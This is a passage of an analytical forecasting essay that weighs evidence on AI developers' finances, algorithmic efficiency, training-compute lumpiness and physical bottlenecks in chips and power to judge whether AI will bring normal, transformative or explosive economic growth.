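The OpenAI rows rely on Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* and The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. The two percentages are probably not comparable. The 43% comes from dividing the leaked figures, while The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an "adjusted" margin of 33% for the same year. OpenAI's margin may therefore have risen since 2025 rather than fallen.

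Revenue at both companies has grown very quickly. OpenAI's rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's rose from $386 million to $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic's revenue then reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About a year earlier, The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* had described a target of $15.2 billion for all of 2026 as part of an ambitious plan.

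Anthropic's margin is the strongest evidence against 1C. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude lower the margin from 85% to 66%, which is still up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic could not earn that margin if open models and distillation had already forced prices down to the cost of inference.

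But a shortage of computing power may explain part of it. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, and a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to cut prices. Anthropic also warns that its margin may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Customers could also leave. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue and that many large clients have no long-term contract. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, which is a sign of rapid adoption but doesn't show that they would find it hard to switch.

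Research costs absorbed the rest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving, partner fees and marketing, and spent about $11.4 billion on everything else, chiefly research and development. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its entire revenue. (The far larger net losses in the headlines, such as Anthropic's $80.7 billion for six months, are mostly accounting charges that arise when a company's own valuation goes up.)

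However, an operating loss doesn't prove that training runs lose money. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and brings in $2 billion the following year, while the developer spends $5 billion on its successor. The company reports a $3 billion loss that year, even though the first model earned twice what it cost. A profit can also mislead, since a developer could report one simply by cutting research and relying on revenue from its last model for a few months.

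Cash flow follows a similar pattern to the operating results. OpenAI used up $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026. In forecasts from early that year, it expected to use $25 billion in 2026 and to stay cash-flow negative until 2030. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. In the third quarter, its adjusted operating margin was 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would need about 20 months to earn back its $12.3 billion of operating losses since 2023, and longer if the costs excluded from the adjusted figure were counted.

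Investors seem confident that Anthropic will earn far more than it does now. Its offering price in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That is roughly 200 times its adjusted operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Whether or not investors are right, they are willing to fund the next training run for now.

### Two readings of fast growth and short lives

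Fast revenue growth combined with models that last six months could mean that each model earns back its cost quickly before a better one replaces it. It could also mean that a developer has to keep spending heavily just to keep its customers. A developer that falls behind would grow more slowly in the first case and lose revenue in the second.

Thezvi thinks Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from roughly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. This favours the first reading only slightly, because the whole market was growing and Anthropic was never far behind.

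For a longer-term test, a forecaster could check whether at least two companies whose main business is AI models report an operating profit for 2028 after all research costs, with research spending higher than in 2027. Limiting the test to these companies excludes Google and Meta, which can cover AI losses with advertising revenue, and the spending requirement excludes companies that became profitable by cutting research. A pass might be twice as likely under limited transformation or explosive growth as under normal growth. The test would do little to distinguish limited transformation from explosive growth, because profits can pay for a chip factory but can't speed up its construction.

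### Where the money goes if developers don't keep it

When competition removes a developer's profits, its customers get the money through lower prices. Suppose running a model costs $10 a task, and it saves one firm $100 a task and another $30. A monopolist that has to charge both firms the same price earns the most by charging just under $100, so only the first firm uses the model, and the total gain is $90. If competition pushes the price down to $10, both firms use it and the total gain is $110. Growth is higher in the short run, but the developer has no profit to put towards its next model.

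Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that most of the gains from AI will go to hardware companies and to the businesses that use the models, because model developers' customers can switch instantly and their suppliers have monopolies. Anthropic's accounts don't fit this well so far. Its spending on computing almost quadrupled in a year but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. Its suppliers also have reasons to keep developers in business. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power and resell its models, though all three also compete with it.

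A collapse in developers' profits would therefore reduce the chance of explosive growth much more than the chance of limited transformation. Businesses could spend a decade finding uses for existing cheap models, which might be enough to make AI a main source of growth. Growth that keeps accelerating also requires better models, so someone must expect to gain from paying for them.

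## Checking where progress comes from and how large each bet is

A profitable developer still has to decide how much to risk on its next model. The decision is harder if progress comes only in large units (1B) and nobody knows in advance whether a method will work at full scale (1D). Suppose a company has $10 billion for research, and each project independently has a 20% chance of success. If projects cost $1 billion each, the company can try ten, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If a single project costs the whole $10 billion, the chance of failure is 80%. Few investors would accept the single large bet, even if the average return were the same.

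### Three indicators that are easy to confuse

| Indicator | What to measure | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers learn most from their largest projects | Whether a smaller experiment could have taught the same lesson | +1B, +1D, +2D |
| Ideas proven small reach full scale slowly and at some risk, as in chipmaking | Years from first experiment to leading product, and the share of ideas that fail on the way | +1D, +2D |
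| Ideas reach full scale within a few years and with little trouble, as in software | The same delay and failure rate | −1D, −2D |

Tracing an idea back to a small experiment doesn't show whether scaling is slow or quick, because both can start that way. A forecaster needs to know how long ideas take to scale and how often they fail. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, scaled slowly. *Spotting the Next Big Thing in Semiconductors* dates its first demonstration to 1986, and chipmakers began using it in volume only around 2019.

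### Two methods, from first paper to leading model

Researchers at Google published the *Transformer*, the design behind most current language models, in June 2017, and it spread quickly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018 and for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 took roughly 8,000 times as much computing as the original experiments.

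Reasoning by reinforcement learning took a little longer. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described STaR, which they used on a model with 6 billion parameters. The model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. Two and a half years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first leading model to rely on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025.

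The delay may have been partly because earlier models weren't good enough. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 64 tries, that chance is 6% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries and 96% for one that succeeds once in twenty.

Both delays are much closer to the software pattern than to the 10 to 12 years Muireall gives for a new type of chip device. But the result depends on the starting date. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and counting from its invention would give reasoning a long delay like lithography's. A fair rule is to start with the first paper that applied the complete method to a language model.

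These two cases also say nothing about the failure rate, because I-know-it-worked examples are the only ones anyone thinks to trace. 

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers rarely publish these failures, so forecasters can only guess at the failure rate, though they can measure the delay fairly well.

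### How developers divide their computing

At the three companies for which estimates exist, most research computing goes to trial runs, synthetic data and models that are never released. The rest goes to *final runs*, which produce the released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared each company's research spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released.

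| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI), July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If followers save on experiments, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

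No equally detailed estimate exists for a leading developer since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected research computing at about $9 billion for 2025. OpenAI therefore spent more on research while using a smaller final training run for its next flagship model. This counts against the idea that progress comes mainly from the largest runs.

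Spending on experiments can make a bet safer. Suppose ten methods look promising, only two work at full scale, and a full-scale trial costs $100 million. Trying all ten costs $1 billion. If a $10 million pilot of each method rules out six of the eight failures, the company spends $100 million on pilots and $400 million on the remaining four trials, half the cost of trying all ten at full scale. A large share of spending on experiments therefore weakens 1B, since a company can stop after any pilot. It would also be expected if scaling were uncertain (1D), because a company that knew which methods worked could skip the pilots.

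### Cheap discoveries whose benefits need scale

Pilots help only if small experiments are a good guide to large ones. Barnett catalogued 36 methods used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers could have discovered about half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Among methods that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computing used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, so discoveries have come to need less computing relative to those runs. However, Barnett counted only the experiments in each method's original paper, leaving out failed attempts and later full-scale tests.

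A cheap discovery can still need a great deal of computing before it pays off. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing a new method saves at different scales. If the new method matches the old one's result with $C/f(C)$ operations instead of $C$, its gain is $f(C)$. For some methods the gain is constant, but for others it grows with scale, roughly as

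$$f(C) = kC^a$$

They compared Transformers with *LSTMs*, the design that Transformers replaced. In their small experiments, the gain rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. They extrapolated the full set of changes to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, though the largest runs used far more.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
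| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. If $a$ is 0.35 and computing grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain over LSTMs rises by a factor of 4.1^0.35 a year, or 64%, simply because developers are running the same method at a larger scale.

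The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale in the table. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated further and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The experiments also left out post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers it likely that reinforcement learning for reasoning also benefits from scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

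The two largest changes provide different evidence on the first indicator. The Transformer's advantage was visible on eight GPUs, so discovering it didn't require a giant project. The better balance between model size and training data corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020, which was wrong partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. Some methods even have opposite effects at different scales. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training data helps small models but can harm large ones.

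### Why efficiency estimates differ so much

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates behind such ranges measure different things.

The estimate at the low end comes from a direct experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gains would give a total of 44 times, but the combined gain was only about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year.

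An estimate near the high end comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how much less computing later models needed to match scores that earlier ones had reached. MIRI's paper is titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, but the median of its trend lines is 16× per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues (2024) fit one to models' errors in predicting text.

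| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Simple benchmarks, at a fixed 10¹⁹ operations |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Text prediction, extrapolated along with growing runs |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Text prediction across published models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (2 to 50) | A combined benchmark index |
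| Epoch AI, author's own guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 times | Catching up with scores already reached |

Catch-up estimates can include distillation, which helps followers much more than the leader, so they are more useful for judging profits (1C) than whether the frontier will keep advancing. They can also be extremely noisy. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, if extrapolated to a year.

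This uncertainty matters most for explosive growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, AI has to take over more research tasks and also do more work per chip. For each of these, he estimates the *return*, which is how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1:

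$$\min(r_{\text{efficiency}},\ r_{\text{capability}}) > 1$$

His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, progress accelerates in 49% of cases. That share is 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so if efficiency gains depend on scale, 49% is probably too high.

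The most useful measurement would compare training recipes at a fixed scale. A forecaster could ask whether the best public training recipe of 2028, at 10²¹ operations, matches the best of 2026 with a tenth of the computing. That would be an efficiency gain of 3.2 times a year, about twice the rate Patel and Han measured. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a match is 0.06 under normal growth, 0.15 under limited transformation and 0.40 under explosive growth. A match would then change a starting forecast of 50% normal growth, 35% limited transformation and 15% explosive growth to 21%, 37% and 42%. Failure to match would change it to 55%, 35% and 10%.

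### How lumpy the spending is

Large spending isn't necessarily lumpy. A simple measure is

$$\text{lumpiness} = \frac{\text{cost of the largest single project}}{\text{annual budget of the company that pays}}$$

OpenAI's final training runs together accounted for 9.6% of its spending on research computing in 2024, so the largest released model cost less than that, though an abandoned run could have cost more. The largest run's share may be rising. If the computing used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the cost of a run grows about 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At those rates, the largest run's share of the budget would double in about three years.

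Data centres are larger individual investments. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At an assumed $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips, building another like it would cost about $38 billion. That is 76% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 but 17% of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon plans to invest, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (July 2026).

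Amazon's figure is higher than its earlier plan, and Alphabet has raised its own plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026). The four large technology companies' combined spending for 2026 is therefore likely to exceed the $725 billion they planned after the first quarter. The companies can spread this money over many sites and cancel some of them, which makes it less like one large bet.

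Renting spreads the cost further. If OpenAI rented the $38 billion data centre for five years at cost, it would pay $7.6 billion a year, or 15% of its 2026 budget. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A long lease shifts part of the risk but doesn't remove it, because somebody still loses money if demand falls.

Chipmaking remains a useful comparison. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics says that TSMC's capital spending has been 30 to 50% of revenue since 2009, and that leading chipmakers commit tens of billions of dollars years before they can be sure of demand.

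### Whether training has become continuous

If models kept learning while people used them, a developer could raise or cut spending from week to week instead of committing to a large training run. Muireall counts this as a sign against 1B. Frequent releases are not enough to show that models are learning this way, since each release can still come from a separate training run.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how developers train models before release in skills such as using a web browser or Excel, with practice environments from a chain of suppliers. A model that learned on the job as people do would need much less of this preparation.

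Large runs also still have start dates that developers can postpone. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August and had also paused other training for two weeks to improve safety. The delay is evidence against continuous training, and it shows that a company can put off a large run for a few weeks without losing the project.

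A practical test is to compare the version of a model in service three months after release with a frozen copy from release day. If the version in service has learned from use and closed at least half the gap between the frozen copy and the model's eventual successor, training has become largely continuous. Improvements to search tools or the software around the model shouldn't count.

### Shared costs and useful theory

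Developers could also make each bet smaller by sharing it. Muireall's examples are common standards and joint funding of a shared model. The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted. It saves everyone some engineering work but doesn't cover any training costs, so it hardly weakens 1B. It could even make profits harder to keep, because it makes it easier for customers to switch models. Joint funding would be much stronger evidence against 1B, but no two leading developers appear to have jointly funded a frontier model.

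AI developers do share research through publication. Barnett attributes only 5 of the 17 methods catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek. The other 12 came from elsewhere, and the outside share may be higher because developers tend to cite their own work.

Theory would also reduce the risk by showing, before anyone pays for a full-scale trial, which methods will fail (−1D, −2D). *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects 2026 to begin an "age of research" after five years of scaling. Most of that research could still be trial and error rather than theory, though. Developers already use *scaling laws*, curves fitted to past runs, to predict results, but the mistaken rule of 2020 was one of these. A stricter test is whether, by the end of 2029, a developer accurately predicts the gain from a new kind of method. The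 developer would have to publish the prediction before running the method with at least 1,000 times as much computing as in any earlier test, and the measured gain would have to come within 20% of the prediction.

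## Checking whether AI speeds up the things it depends on

A developer with plenty of money and good ideas still needs chips, buildings and electricity. If AI doesn't shorten the time it takes to supply them, AI can become a main source of growth, but growth can't keep accelerating for long. Drivers 2A to 2D therefore matter most for telling limited transformation from explosive growth.

Suppose 60% of the time in a chip development cycle is physical work that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the other 40% ten times faster, the cycle takes 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, so it runs 1.56 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the cycle could run at most 1.67 times as fast, even if the other 40% took no time.

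Three of the drivers determine how large the slow part is. Limited generality (2A) leaves some of the desk work to people, while physical steps that must happen in order (2C) and experiments that theory can't replace (2D) make up the rest. Limited headroom (2B) instead reduces the gain from each cycle. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's next major manufacturing process, A14, will fit nearly 20% more circuitry into a given area than the current one, N2. With one new process every three years, density would grow by 6.3% a year. A cycle 1.56 times as fast would raise that to 10%, far below the 41% a year that chipmakers achieved when density doubled every two years.

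### From chip design to a connected data centre

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers need two to three years of learning to design a complex chip for a new process, according to Tom's Hardware. AI's contribution so far is hard to measure. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* found little public evidence beyond a 6.2% reduction in wire length on one of Google's TPUs, though it says Google's system probably saved design time too. It also argues that AI will run into limits because nobody knows a quick way to find the best possible layout for a large chip. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because human engineers can't find the best layout either and AI only has to find a good one sooner. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues still presented AI-driven chip design as a goal for the coming decade.

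Factories take longer. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a new one takes two to three years to build, then one to two more years to reach full output. In July he said there were no shortcuts in taking a process like A14 from development to high-volume production, which he put at five to seven years.

TSMC's recent schedules show little sign of a change. In April, *TSMC Q1 Earnings* gave the second half of 2027 as the start of volume production at the company's second Arizona factory. 张's report on the October earnings call, *台积电法说会*, says TSMC has brought this forward to the third quarter of 2027, which was within the earlier range. TSMC also announced an extra factory in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. But work on a site can begin before a company announces it, and TSMC attributed its decision to add the factory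 to strong demand.

A long lead time doesn't by itself prevent fast growth, because a company can build many factories at once. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way, is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one, and expects revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. The lead time matters when growth keeps speeding up. If output doubled every two and a half years, the economy would quadruple while a company spent five years planning and building a factory.

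A wafer of 2-nanometre chips typically spends 120 days in the factory, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, promises 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. However, its factory won't begin mass production until 2027, and the method doesn't depend on AI.

There is room for improvement, because wafers spend most of their time waiting for machines, as EmbeddedRelated explains. In a simple queue, the average wait is proportional to

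$$\frac{u}{1-u}$$

where $u$ is the share of time the machine is busy. At 95% the ratio is 19, and at 90% it is 9. A factory could therefore halve its queues by giving up about a twentieth of its output, but a factory with more orders than it can fill has little reason to do so. Better scheduling by AI might shorten the wait without that sacrifice. The main benefit would be faster learning, since an engineer who needs the result of one full production run before starting the next gets three results a year at 120 days each and seven at 50.

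TSMC doesn't expect a shortage of equipment, because it plans its orders with suppliers well in advance. New kinds of equipment take longer to come into use. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first High-NA machine, which prints finer patterns than earlier lithography machines, to Intel in December 2023. TSMC doesn't plan to use the technology until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

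Getting power can take as long as building a factory. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) reports that the typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. PJM, the largest US grid operator, and Google announced in 2025 that they would use AI to speed up the connection process. That could shorten the paperwork and engineering studies, but people still have to build the lines and transformers. Developers also need permission to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

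| Stage | What to time | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | From first work on a new process to a finished design | 2 to 3 years |
| Factory | From start of construction to full output | 3 to 5 years |
| Manufacture | A wafer's time in the factory, at 2 nanometres | 120 days |
| New equipment | From first delivery of a new type to volume use at TSMC | 6 to 7 years (planned) |
| Power | From connection request to operation, US power projects | Nearly 5 years |

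A forecaster could ask whether at least three of these five durations have halved by the end of 2032. A reduction should count even if AI didn't cause it, because faster growth needs shorter delays, whatever shortens them. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of passing this test is 0.01 under normal growth, 0.05 under limited transformation and 0.35 under explosive growth. If the forecaster starts with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% for the three outcomes, a pass would raise the probability of explosive growth to 70%, and a failure would lower it to 11%. The likelihood ratio between explosive growth and limited transformation is 7 in this example, and few other indicators distinguish the two so well.

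### Roadmaps that still hold

Chipmakers plan far ahead partly because they expect no sudden acceleration. Muireall counts stable roadmaps that extend 10 to 15 years as a sign of physical bottlenecks and slow experiments (+2C, +2D). In 2022 imec, a Belgian chip research centre, presented a roadmap to 2036 that put the 2-nanometre generation in 2024 and the A14 generation in 2026. TSMC began volume production of N2, its 2-nanometre process, in late 2025 and plans A14 for 2028, so the dates have slipped by one to two years. The comparison is rough because companies choose their own names for processes, but delays are hard to reconcile with AI speeding up the work.

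The ten-year plan from Chen and colleagues looks much more ambitious. Its goal is to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient, which means doubling efficiency every year. Because this is a target rather than a schedule, and includes gains from better models and software, it provides little evidence about whether chipmaking is speeding up.

Muireall's indicator on cost and time trends (+2A, +2B, +2C) is whether progress keeps getting more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI reversed that trend, chipmakers would get more improvement from each dollar of research. A simpler public test is whether TSMC starts volume production of A14's full successor within 18 months of starting A14's. A13 and A12, both due in 2029,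 shouldn't count, because TSMC describes them as extensions of A14.

### Replacing slow experiments

Chipmakers develop new processes largely by trial and error, so they would benefit greatly if AI chose better experiments, ran them faster or made them unnecessary. All three approaches have produced strong results, though mostly under easier conditions than those in a chip factory.

For **choosing experiments**, the most relevant study is *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik and colleagues, 2023), from the equipment maker Lam Research. Engineers and algorithms competed to tune a simulated step in chipmaking at the lowest cost. The best approach was for an expert to make the early progress and then hand over to an algorithm. This cost half as much as the expert working alone, which is a good baseline. However, people were better than the algorithms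 at the beginning, and a simulation can't reveal physical effects that its programmers left out.

**Automated laboratories** can run experiments day and night. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found catalyst mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The baseline is weaker here, because nobody gave a human team the same task and the same amount of time. Checking the results can also become a bottleneck. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that an automated laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but Leeman and colleagues re-examined the work in 2024 and concluded that it had produced no new materials.

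**Simulation** has made the most impressive gains in scale. Jia and colleagues (2020) trained a model on quantum-mechanical calculations and used it to simulate more than 100 million atoms, whereas conventional simulations of similar accuracy could handle thousands at most. Their method simulated about one nanosecond of physical time per day of computing. At that rate, one second would take 2.7 million years, and many steps in chipmaking last for seconds or minutes. A model trained this way also reproduces the errors of the calculations it learned from. Luise and colleagues (2025) worked on accuracy instead. Their learned method met chemists' usual standard of accuracy for the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms, using roughly as much computation as a fast standard method, but small molecules are much simpler than the surfaces and defects that matter in a chip.

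These results weaken 2D somewhat, but Muireall's indicator requires simulation to become both much faster and much more accurate across the main methods. For chipmaking, a good test would be whether a manufacturer reports developing a new process with half as many test wafers as the previous one needed.

### Robots, fusion and computing beyond silicon

Robots could speed up construction and the installation of machines. Chen and colleagues say that a lack of common benchmarks and data is holding back work on robots and other physical AI. That lack also makes demonstrations hard to compare, so construction productivity remains a better test.

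Practical fusion would weaken 2C only after companies had built fusion plants and connected them to the grid. The benefit would have to come from making more power available sooner, because cheaper power would save little. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* puts energy at 5 to 10% of the cost of a data centre, so even free electricity would cut that cost by at most a tenth.

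The same post gives reasons to doubt alternatives to silicon. Optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors, and several companies that set out to build optical computers now make optical links for ordinary data centres. But slow progress makes silicon easier to overtake, and at 6.3% a year, density would rise only 2.5-fold in 15 years. Muireall's indicator (−2B) would be met if a working product used a new technology that could credibly beat that gain at a similar cost.

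### Much more code, slightly more software

AI has run into bottlenecks even in software, which has no factories or grid connections. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

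| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still review the code, combine the pieces and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI output $X$ and human effort $H$ had equal weight in a single stage of production, its output would be

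$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Starting with $X = H = 1$, doubling the AI output raises $Y$ by 21%. Unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%.

The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it can measure quality only indirectly. Developers who adopt a new tool may also be about to start a busy period, although the researchers found no difference in earlier trends between adopters and the comparison group. The study's results are consistent with evidence from four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

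A bottleneck in code review is less permanent than one in construction, because AI could learn to do the reviewing. If newer tools ease the bottleneck, the gain in releases should rise towards 100% of the gain in commits, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figures don't yet show such a rise. The share was 31% with autocomplete alone, where commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, and 25% with all three generations of tools.

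### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback loop in AI research would keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power. In their model, it does so if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, with the growth of research effort, $g_R$. They assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, measures how much capability rises with efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the increase in research effort from one more index point, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

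Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Spreading the fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16 = 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now but is getting stronger.

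Different inputs could reverse the conclusion or strengthen it. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one Epoch AI researcher has guessed, the first term would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% figure. But the fourfold gain is self-reported and applies only to the engineers' own work. If people account for a third of research spending and computing for most of the rest, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 3% per index point, well below either threshold. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

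Physical bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration that had begun. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ as

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more chips. The loop would then be limited by how long it takes to build the factories and power connections in the earlier table.

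### What the developers claim

AI developers make a stronger case for acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that helped with snippets of code to agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the report's main figures are that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and that code output per person has grown eightfold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028.

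The eightfold figure is weak evidence of faster research, because GitHub developers wrote 17 times as much code but made only 1.3 times as many releases. Another result in the same report is more relevant because it concerns judgement, which may be the next bottleneck. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, choosing one next step well is easier than directing a project for months.

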